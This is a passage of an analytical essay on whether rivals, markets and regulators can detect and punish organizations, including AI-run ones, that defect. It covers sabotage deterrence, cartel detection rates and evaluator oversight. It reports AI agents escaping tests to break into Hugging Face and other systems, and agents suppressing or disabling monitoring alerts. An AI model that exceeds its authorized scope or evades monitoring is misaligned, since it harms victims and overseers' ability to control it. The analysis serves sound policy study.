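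Hui doubts that balancing was the main reason Europe remained a system of separate states. The early contenders, France and the Habsburgs, hired mercenaries, borrowed on terms they could not sustain and sold public offices. They could beat weaker neighbours but rarely held or profited from what they conquered. Revolutionary France replaced these practices with conscription, national taxes and promotion by merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to conquering his rivals, as Qin had done. Hui's argument is compatible with Levy and Thompson's finding, since they counted coalitions and Hui asks why conquest failed. But if Hui is right, the success of coalitions against badly organized monarchies is little evidence of how rivals would fare against a well-organized aggressor.

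Napoleon's reforms were so new that they alarmed everyone, whereas Qin's had looked like a continuation of earlier ones. Napoleon also faced Britain, which consistently opposed him and paid other states to join the fight. Qi Haixia argues that ancient China had no equivalent of Britain. The state of Qi was the natural candidate because it was strong and on the edge of the system, but the attack of 284 BC nearly destroyed it, and it stayed neutral for most of its remaining years.

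A backer of this kind can matter more than its own fighting strength suggests. In the earlier example of five rivals facing a defector of strength 3, nobody would resist alone if joining meant a loss of 12, but all five would join if the loss were 9. A backer that paid each rival 3 would cut the loss from 12 to 9 and so bring in all five. Among AI developers, a rich government or a major chip supplier could be such a backer, provided it did not earn more by selling to the defector.

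### Why states hold back

Each threatened state would like another to do the fighting. In 1990 the political scientists Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared the two world wars to explain when states leave the fighting to others. Before 1914, leaders expected attacks to succeed quickly, so they could not risk letting an ally be defeated. In the 1930s, British, French and Soviet leaders expected defenders to hold out for a long time, so each could hope that another country would wear Germany down.

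For AI-run organizations, this suggests that rivals are more likely to leave resistance to others when they expect a defector's first victim to hold out. If they expect it to fall within days, they have a strong reason to help at once, but they may not be able to organize help in time.

States far from a rising power are also tempted to wait. Kaufman and colleagues describe the usual expectation that neighbours resist a rising power more than distant states do, because they are its most likely victims and can fight close to home. Organizations on a computer network are all effectively neighbours. This should make AI-run organizations more alert to a distant defector than kingdoms were, though it also gives the defector many victims to choose from.

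Some states go beyond standing aside and join the stronger side. The political scientist Randall Schweller called this "bandwagoning for profit". Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly beaten it. In Schweller's view, states content with the existing order balance against a powerful challenger to protect it, while discontented states join the challenger to share the spoils. A struggling AI company might similarly accept the leader's best model and a share of its customers in return for staying quiet about a break-in. Punishing a defector therefore requires enough rivals that value the existing order, as well as enough that are strong.

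States can also find it hard to tell whom to balance against. In a system with several ambitious powers, weakening one may clear the way for another, as the attack on Qi did for Qin. If three AI developers are closely matched, the smaller ones might combine against the current leader and hand the lead to one better at hiding its intentions.

Even a government that recognizes the danger may be too divided to respond. Reforms that strengthen a state usually take privileges away from powerful people, who therefore resist them. Hui adds that states want to reform most when they are in trouble, which is also when they are least able to. Outsiders can also exploit internal divisions, as Qin did with its bribes. An AI-run organization may have fewer officials to bribe, but it still has owners, and a defector could offer them a profitable contract.

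### Four years with the only bomb

A state that pulls far ahead does not always try to rule the rest. The United States tested its first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. During those four years, the United States did not use its monopoly to impose its will on the world or to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin from 1948 to 1949.

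One explanation is that the monopoly gave the United States less power than it seems to have. The United States had only 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, with few aircraft able to deliver them. The bombs could have destroyed several cities but might not have defeated the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe. If this is right, the Soviet Union could still retaliate effectively, and the American lead fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

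Others emphasize Americans' reluctance to attack. The public wanted soldiers home after a long war, and many officials thought an unprovoked nuclear attack would be monstrous. The United States also had much to lose, because an attack on Moscow would have frightened its friends as well as its enemies. Western European governments wanted American protection, and in 1949 they joined the United States in NATO, which resembles the alliances that Levy and Thompson found around leading sea powers.

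Overconfidence may have contributed. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that expects to keep its lead for years feels less pressure to use it immediately.

These explanations are hard to separate with a single case, and they have different implications for AI. If the shortage of bombs was decisive, the case gives little reason to expect similar restraint with AI, because a developer can copy a finished model in minutes and is limited mainly by the chips to run it. If restraint came from public opinion and the wish to keep allies, the same pressures might restrain a democratic government, but less obviously an organization whose AI systems make most of the decisions. The case also gives little support to the idea that a coalition stops the leader, because the monopoly ended when the main rival copied the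 weapon with help from its spies.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, relies on states to react much faster than Qin's neighbours did. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have two reasons to attack a project racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The project's owner could dominate them if it succeeds, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. The second reason gives a rival a motive to strike even if it trusts the other government's intentions.

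To carry out the threat, rivals have to know whether a large data centre is training a dangerous model or answering ordinary customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage can provide much of this information. They claim that one undisclosed flaw in the messaging program Slack, or in the iPhone, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI might inspect the code on site and report only whether the project complied, so the owner would not have to reveal its secrets to foreign experts.

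The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. The next steps are overt cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres. The most severe responses are large-scale attacks and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider the threat credible because data centres are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it after it was finished. The group would like states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which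 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

Attacks on a rival's AI project could escalate into a general war. Proponents say states should reduce this risk by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles. These measures would probably help, but they depend on the victim reading an attack correctly. If a region loses electricity, its government might not know whether a rival is targeting one AI project or preparing an invasion.

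Keeping sabotage secret can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail unpredictably, which helps saboteurs hide. But a developer that blames bad luck for a failed run will try again. They could reply that a rival can announce its general readiness to sabotage while hiding individual attacks. That works only if developers believe the announcement, and the best proof would be an attack that the rival admits to.

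Sabotage may delay a project without deterring its owner from trying again. Suppose the owner loses 10 if an attempt fails and gains the prize of 10,000 used in earlier examples if it succeeds. An attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success is worth 100 on average, ten times the loss from a failure. If rivals stop each attempt 95 per cent of the time and the owner makes one every year, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds within ten years. To deter the owner, rivals would have to threaten something worth much more than the data centre, which brings back the danger of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will postpone superintelligence and give states a reason to agree on verification.

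Other researchers doubt that states would strike at all. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite several who think that even very powerful AI would probably not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because the owner would still face nuclear retaliation. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal might therefore prefer living with a stronger rival to risking war. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might undermine an arsenal, such as finding submarines or intercepting missiles. They also describe a lesser "subnuclear dominance", in which one state could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence. It is much less clear whether that prospect would justify attacking another great power. Estimates of the risk of preventive war differ widely, and Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

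Qin's history suggests that states may also respond late when a rival gains in small steps. Qin provoked strong coalitions when it conquered a major state, which nobody could miss. Training a somewhat larger model than last year's is more like taking another city. Unless states agree beforehand on something visible that will count as a violation, each may wait for clearer evidence.

The MAIM proposal also barely addresses private companies, which currently build most of the leading models. The easiest way to punish such a company would be for its own government to shut it down with a court order, but that government may gain the most from the company's success. A foreign state would have to commit an act of war to do the same.

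### Could a leader reassure its rivals?

In a later defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook what a leading state could do to earn trust. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the ability to.

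Ordinary promises would not achieve this, because of the commitment problem Powell and Fearon described. One difficulty is that a penalty that seems large now may be trivial later. If a government pledges $100 billion as security for its good behaviour and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, losing the money will hardly matter.

Intentions can change too. The officials who make a promise may lose the next election, or power may change what they want. Models of costly signals usually assume that each state's aims stay fixed, and Patell and Guest show formally that a signal can stop being credible when those aims change. An AI-run organization's aims could be more stable, since a trained model can stay exactly the same for years, but its owner can also replace the model in an afternoon.

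Patell and Guest therefore distinguish signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which are measures that would make an attack very difficult or impossible even for a leader that wanted one. Signals that only convey information fail if the prize is large enough, because an aggressive leader would imitate a peaceful one until it was strong enough to attack. The more immediate steps they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and changing the government's rules on who may use powerful AI. The measures that might work best depend on technology that does not exist yet.

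Complete reassurance may not be necessary, however, because an adversary may doubt any of the steps that would lead to its destruction. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy other states. The adversary's overall risk of being destroyed this way is 6 per cent. If it would start a preventive war only when that risk exceeded 5 per cent, lowering the last probability from 30 to 15 per cent would cut the risk to 3 per cent and prevent the war. Patell and Guest stress that this kind of uncertainty makes restraint much more practical than the worst case implies.

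Reassurance could therefore help an honest leader avoid an early attack. But a company may not be able to reassure a foreign government by itself. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Even a company that behaves well could draw an attack intended for its government.

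### When limits stop being enforceable

Governments might also lose the ability to act while still deciding whether to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this could happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. He assumes a system in which states ban training above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance.

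Such a system works best while training a dangerous model takes a large and visible cluster of chips. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, and the number of chips falls in proportion to the computing power, it will need 1,000 in a little over four years at the slow rate and in under 14 months at the fast one. A threat to bomb large data centres would then not cover the projects that mattered.

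Stopping a developer becomes even harder once it has finished training. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If rivals destroy the data centre after training, copies may survive elsewhere, and even an owner that deleted them all might be unable to prove it. For MAIM, the escape time could therefore end the day training finishes, long before the owner has used the model against anyone.

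Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose control and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, including a lack of deterrence and enforcement and a refusal by states to accept international verification. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. A model counts as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to develop another that can, or be modified to do either.

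These are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, and they depend partly on that broad definition. If a model that speeds up AI research counts as dangerous, the point of no return comes much earlier than if only a working weapon counts. He thinks it may be impossible to know in advance where that point lies, so he recommends preparing now, while chip production is concentrated in a few factories and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Tracking new chips and preparing inspections would cost far less than halting development, and governments could do both before agreeing on whether a halt is necessary.

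## Do markets and regulators catch and punish firms that defect?

When a company cheats, customers may buy elsewhere, lenders may charge more interest or stop lending, and partners may end joint projects. The company then loses the profit that their trust would have brought.

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when this loss is large enough to keep a company honest. In their model, no court enforces contracts, and buyers can judge quality only after they have paid. A company can charge for good work and deliver bad work only once, because every buyer then learns of it and won't pay that company for good work again.

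Even when news travels this well, the company may still cheat. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing good quality, an honest company earns nothing above its costs. It then loses nothing when its customers leave, so it will always cheat, and buyers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality. For honesty to be more profitable, the price has to stay above cost, and the earlier limit on the gain from defecting then applies, with detection certain. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a year of cheating has to bring in less than 21 times a year's honest profit.

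The cloud company in the earlier example had less reason to stay honest once competition cut its profits. In Klein and Leffler's model, perfect competition removes that reason entirely. A company can restore its reason to stay honest by investing in something it could not resell, such as a brand, because it would lose that investment if its customers left. A data centre is a poor guarantee because others would buy the chips, and an AI-run organization could keep using them for its own purposes without any customers.

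The model covers broken promises to customers and assumes the government handles theft. This limit matters for the AI defections that seem most dangerous. If a company breaks into a stranger's network, the victim may never have bought anything from it, and its own customers are served as well as before. Those customers would leave only if they objected on principle or feared being next.

### When customers stay

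Customers can punish cheating only if they notice it and know which company did it. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell one company's product from another's, a company that cheats reduces sales for the whole industry and bears only part of the loss. In a market of ten equal-sized companies, it bears about a tenth.

Even a firm known to have cheated may keep its customers if they have nowhere else to go. If it serves 40 per cent of a market and its competitors have spare capacity for another 5 per cent of the market, only one in eight of its customers can switch. AI developers could easily be in this position, since a developer whose chips are all in use has to wait for more before it can take on many new customers.

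Switching developers can also cost more than staying. A hospital that has built its records system around one developer's model might have to spend $2 million to rebuild it around another. If it expects further cheating to cost it $200,000 a year, the switch would take ten years to pay for itself, and the hospital may plan to replace the system before then.

Governments have a similar problem with a company that is too important to lose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026. About half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Driving either company away would therefore hurt California. The state sued OpenAI anyway that November, though its dependence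 may still affect how heavy a penalty it seeks.

### How often do cheats get caught?

The best long-run figures concern cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) puts the chance that the American authorities would indict such a conspiracy in a given year at 13 to 17 per cent at most, based on 184 convictions from 1961 to 1988. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) found a chance of about 13 per cent in the European Union, based on 86 convictions from 1969 to 2007.

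Both studies based their estimates on how long the convicted cartels had lasted. If a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, that chance is one divided by the average life in years. An average of six and a half years therefore gives about 15 per cent a year.

Harrington and Wei show in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that many economists, including Harrington himself, have misread this number as the chance of getting caught. It is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, and cartels also collapse when market conditions change or members stop cooperating. The chance of getting caught can be no higher and may be much lower. Suppose 15 per cent of cartels end each year. If 12 per cent end because the authorities catch them, about a fifth are never caught. If only 3 per cent do, about four fifths are never caught. Convicted cartels would have the same average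 life in both cases, so we cannot tell from data on them which is true.

Even a cartel detection rate of 15 per cent a year would be far too low for some of the defections considered earlier. In the example of the broken cap on computing power, rivals had to discover the breach within 60 days to stop the defector in time. At that rate, they would have less than a 3 per cent chance of doing so. But cartels are harder to detect than some other defections. A cartel's customers see only a high price, which could have many causes, while a break-in leaves traces on the victim's machines. Cartel members' closest competitors also often belong to the cartel, so they have no wish to report it. A secret training run is probably easier to detect than a cartel because competitors would be glad to expose it, although harder than a break-in because it has no immediate victim.

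Authorities try to turn cartel members against one another by offering amnesty to those that confess. *Price Fixing Hits Home*, an analysis of more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that a stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up. It did find some evidence that fewer cartels formed under the stronger policy.

To deter cartels, fines must be large enough to account for the chance of escaping detection. If a cartel gains its members $10 million a year and the authorities have a 15 per cent chance of catching it each year, the fine must be about $67 million to cancel the expected gain. Monnier and Combe (2011), in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, compared fines with illicit gains in 64 European decisions and judged the fines moderate, regardless of the chance of detection. But Harrington and Wei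 cite a 2011 study by Allain and colleagues that found evidence against the claim that Europe deters cartels too little.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, searching about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, regulators outside the financial markets 13 per cent, the media 13 per cent and auditors 10 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed only 7 per cent. Shareholders, who had the most money at stake, exposed 3 per cent.

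Dyck and colleagues explain this partly by how easily different people can find evidence of fraud. Employees and industry regulators come across it in their normal work, whereas outsiders have to search for it. An AI-run organization may be harder to catch because AI systems do most of the work, so fewer people are there to come across evidence. Competitors would then have to rely more on what they can observe from outside.

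The 216 cases cannot show how many frauds went undetected, but the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001 makes a rough estimate possible. New auditors, journalists and investors intensely scrutinised its former clients, although those clients had apparently been no more dishonest than other companies. If, for example, ordinary scrutiny exposes one fraud per hundred companies and intense scrutiny exposes three, then ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of all frauds, and fewer if even intense scrutiny misses some. The actual figures point to about a third, with a margin of error from 24 to 45 per cent. This is the chance of catching a fraud at all, whereas the cartel figures are chances per year.

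### When AI agents broke into other organizations

In 2026, AI agents belonging to several developers got into computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task without step-by-step instructions. These incidents provide some evidence of how quickly people notice an intrusion, work out who is responsible and respond.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when they escaped the test environment. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems and reached five datasets that seemed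 related to such tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, notes that by OpenAI's account, it learned it had lost control of its agents only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it about the attack days later. This supports the balance-of-power argument's assumption that outsiders can detect a defection. But OpenAI's investigation helped establish that the agents were its own, and a company that had ordered the break-in would presumably have denied it.

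Another intrusion took much longer to be reported. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data through a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until 10 September, 84 days later. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* quotes OpenAI as saying it had reviewed its models' activity more broadly and notified the organizations affected. The June intrusion may therefore have become known only because Hugging Face noticed the one in July.

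Anthropic and Google have also disclosed breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's breaches happened in badly configured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so the earliest may have stayed out of public view for three months or more.

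| Incident | Act | Discovery | Attribution | Disclosure | Found by | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Disclosed by Anthropic itself | Anthropic paused some tests and training |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 10 September | By 10 September | 10 September, to the government | Probably OpenAI, in a later review | California cited intrusions into Australian government sites in its lawsuit |
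| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | By 16 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Training pause, official inquiries, lawsuit |
| Outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within minutes | Immediate, in OpenAI's own training run | By 25 September | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other work |

In the last case, an agent in a training run reached a chatbot outside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint, no automatic system stopped the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Two hours is much shorter than the 60 days rivals needed to respond in the earlier example, but it is a long time for software that can take thousands of actions in a few days. It took this long even though OpenAI was stopping its own machines and needed no one's permission.

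Public disclosures are incomplete. When California sued in November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but it had told the state's investigators of more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and some may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. Neither number includes incidents that nobody has discovered. The table also probably makes detection look faster than it is, because an intrusion that takes years to discover could not yet appear in it.

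### What did it cost the developers?

The developers themselves responded most quickly. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, and any testing or use with tools, for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

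These pauses may have set developers back more than any penalty so far. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that makes no progress for two weeks falls about 8 per cent behind a competitor that carries on. OpenAI did not stop all its work in August, so it probably lost less than that. The developers also chose how long to pause, and one trying to pull ahead of its rivals would hardly have paused at all.

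Officials began questioning OpenAI soon after its announcement in July. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman with questions (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

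California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a binding agreement with OpenAI from the previous year, when he approved the company's restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says the agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta's investigation became public in early September. He subpoenaed the company in October and sued it on 16 November.

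The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, then broke its own internal policies to develop models faster. If this is true, OpenAI gained by breaking a commitment that others relied on. That is closer to defection than the break-in itself, since nobody claims that OpenAI ordered its agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). By mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

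California filed its lawsuit 130 days after the first recorded actions of the attack. The defector in the earlier example needed only 120 days to become too strong to punish. The lawsuit also doesn't stop anything until a judge issues an order. A court can be a good place to punish a company, but it offers little protection if the company will be out of reach in three years.

The state is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations by the two OpenAI entities named in the lawsuit, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each entity would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the lawsuit would force the company to monitor its models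 and secure its test environments. These orders could cost OpenAI far more than a small penalty, especially if they slowed its research.

Hugging Face had asked for compensation much sooner. It wanted $100 million worth of computing power and the complete records of what the agents had done. By 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Without the records, a victim cannot check for itself what the agents took or whether they tried something similar elsewhere. California also complains about access to records, saying OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

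Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. In August, the Business Times put OpenAI's yearly revenue at over $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The two figures may not measure the same thing, a new flagship model came out between them, and revenue might have grown even faster without the attack. At $70 billion a year, the computing power that Hugging Face asked for is worth about half a day's revenue, and the $400,000 penalty is about three minutes' revenue.

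This is roughly what Klein and Leffler's model would suggest. Hugging Face suffered the harm, while most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing and had no reason to think they were paying for worse work than before. Switching suppliers also doesn't punish any of them when every large supplier has the same fault. A customer that objected might have moved to Anthropic and then learned on 30 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations.

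These incidents are a limited test of the argument about rival organizations. The agents were being tested or trained, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and no organization was using them to seize power. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that they might have been able to hide. A real defector would try to leave no traces, deny what others found and use the delay to become stronger, so detection and attribution would probably take longer. But the response might also be stronger, because governments that treat an accident as a consumer protection matter might treat a deliberate attack as a crime or an act of war and act within days.

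### Watching from the inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

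Such evaluators could see things that competitors cannot. With access to the training code, they might notice a new method or a run larger than a treaty allows. They could also partly replace the employees who would have come across fraud in a company with more human staff.

The record of financial auditors suggests that access to a company isn't enough to ensure that inspectors expose wrongdoing. Auditors could see the accounts of the companies that Dyck and colleagues studied, but they exposed only a tenth of the frauds. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who kept quiet, and the study found no significant evidence that exposing fraud won them other clients. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for its income or access would have a similar reason to keep quiet about what it finds. A levy on all developers could fund the evaluators instead, and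 a public body could decide which developers each one inspects.

Auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6 to 24 per cent after a new American auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud in 2002. The standard may not explain the whole increase, since the Enron and WorldCom scandals had made everyone more suspicious at about the same time. The SEC's share also doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent. And a larger share of detected frauds does not prove that more frauds came to light. Still, the change is large enough to suggest that evaluators should have a legal duty to search for violations, not just permission.

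Evaluators would also need access to the right work. Those who monitor only pre-release tests might have seen the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, but not the September incident, which happened during training. Even with full access, they could examine only a sample of what a large developer does. If they checked a random 5 per cent of all runs, they would have a 5 per cent chance of catching a defection that takes a single run, but a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one run of a defection that takes fifty. Random checks work much better against a long secret training programme than against a break-in that lasts a weekend. They don't work at all against runs on a cluster that the developer has not disclosed.

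Four evaluators may help less if they all read the same records. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If agents can suppress or disable the logs that every evaluator relies on, all four will miss the same incident. An evaluator that measured electricity use and network traffic itself would be a more independent check.

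Whom the evaluators tell matters just as much. An evaluator who reports a violation only to the developer may not shorten the detection lag at all, because rivals and regulators still wouldn't know about it. Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality, since a competitor could profit from a description of their methods, but an evaluator could tell a regulator that a violation has occurred and roughly how serious it is without revealing those methods. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, calls for outside auditors but is voluntary, so a company that dislikes what its auditor finds could withdraw from it.

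Rewards could also encourage AI developers' own employees to report wrongdoing. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such rewards are common in healthcare, because the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Successful claimants in Dyck and colleagues' sample received $46.7 million on average. Without a reward, employees often lose by speaking up. In 82 per cent of the cases in which an employee was named, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. An AI developer's secret training run might not defraud the government of any money, so a reward might have to come from another source, such as the developer's fine.

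Finally, evaluators could have the authority to stop a run themselves. In September, this might have saved much of the two hours between detection and the human reviewers' intervention. But evaluators would sometimes stop harmless runs by mistake, and losing a day of work on its largest cluster is expensive for a developer. A developer might be more willing to accept that risk if its competitors' evaluators had the same power.

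## Do many defenders help if attack is easier than defence?

Rivals can punish a defector only if they survive what it does. Suppose twenty organizations each have $20 million to spend on attack or defence. There are 100 cities, and destroying one costs $1 million while protecting one costs $10 million. If nineteen organizations spend everything on defence, they can protect 38 cities, and the twentieth can destroy any 20 of the other 62. A twenty-first organization could pay to protect two more cities, but it would also be another possible attacker.

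Perfect parity does not prevent the disaster in this example. The outcome depends instead on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend.

### Destroying and capturing

An attack can destroy its victims without benefiting the defector. An organization that destroys twenty cities, for example, may gain nothing from it. If the cloud company in the earlier examples takes over its competitors' machines, it gains chips, data and customers that it can still use next year, but it gains none of these if it wipes the machines.

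Destruction can add to a defector's power if it weakens rivals more than the defector. At a decisiveness (m) of 2, the defector of strength 3 has a 26 per cent chance of beating its five rivals of strength 1 together. If it first destroys three fifths of their force and keeps its own, its chance rises to 69 per cent. A virus that weakened all six by the same proportion would leave the defector's chance at 26 per cent.

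Rivals cannot deter an organization that wants the destruction itself, or one that causes it by accident.

### A bomb that anyone could build

Scott Alexander worried mainly about accidents in *Should AI Be Open?*, his reply to OpenAI's founders. He imagined a group of wealthy and educated people in the 1920s who fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. Their physicists discover how to build one from Model T engine parts, without uranium. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb explodes and destroys the hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, the group sends instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

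Alexander then described AI development as a race. Dr. Good tests his system until he is confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral skips the tests to finish first. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might have if the best researchers join him. If he is two years ahead and testing takes one year, he finishes first. But if he publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can run them immediately, and the most careless developer determines how fast everyone moves.

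Alexander accepted that openness might work if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control, because many roughly equal systems would then exist and people could adjust them until they cooperated. He also thought a government would probably act once it noticed somebody becoming a quarter as powerful as itself, so an AI user could overpower a government only by gaining power too fast for it to respond. If that was possible, he argued, it was a reason not to give everyone the research.

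By August 2026 he had become neutral about open-weight models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, he explained that the early critics had not known how much AI would depend on computing power and large-scale training. They had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy run a leading laboratory. In fact, people who download a model can use it and retrain it to misbehave, but they cannot develop it into something better than the leading laboratories have.

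Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are safe and an open one turns out to be dangerous, that leaves six months to warn people and prepare, and he expects the offence-defence balance to favour the defenders even after that. But the safety of the closed models is a big assumption, since he also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

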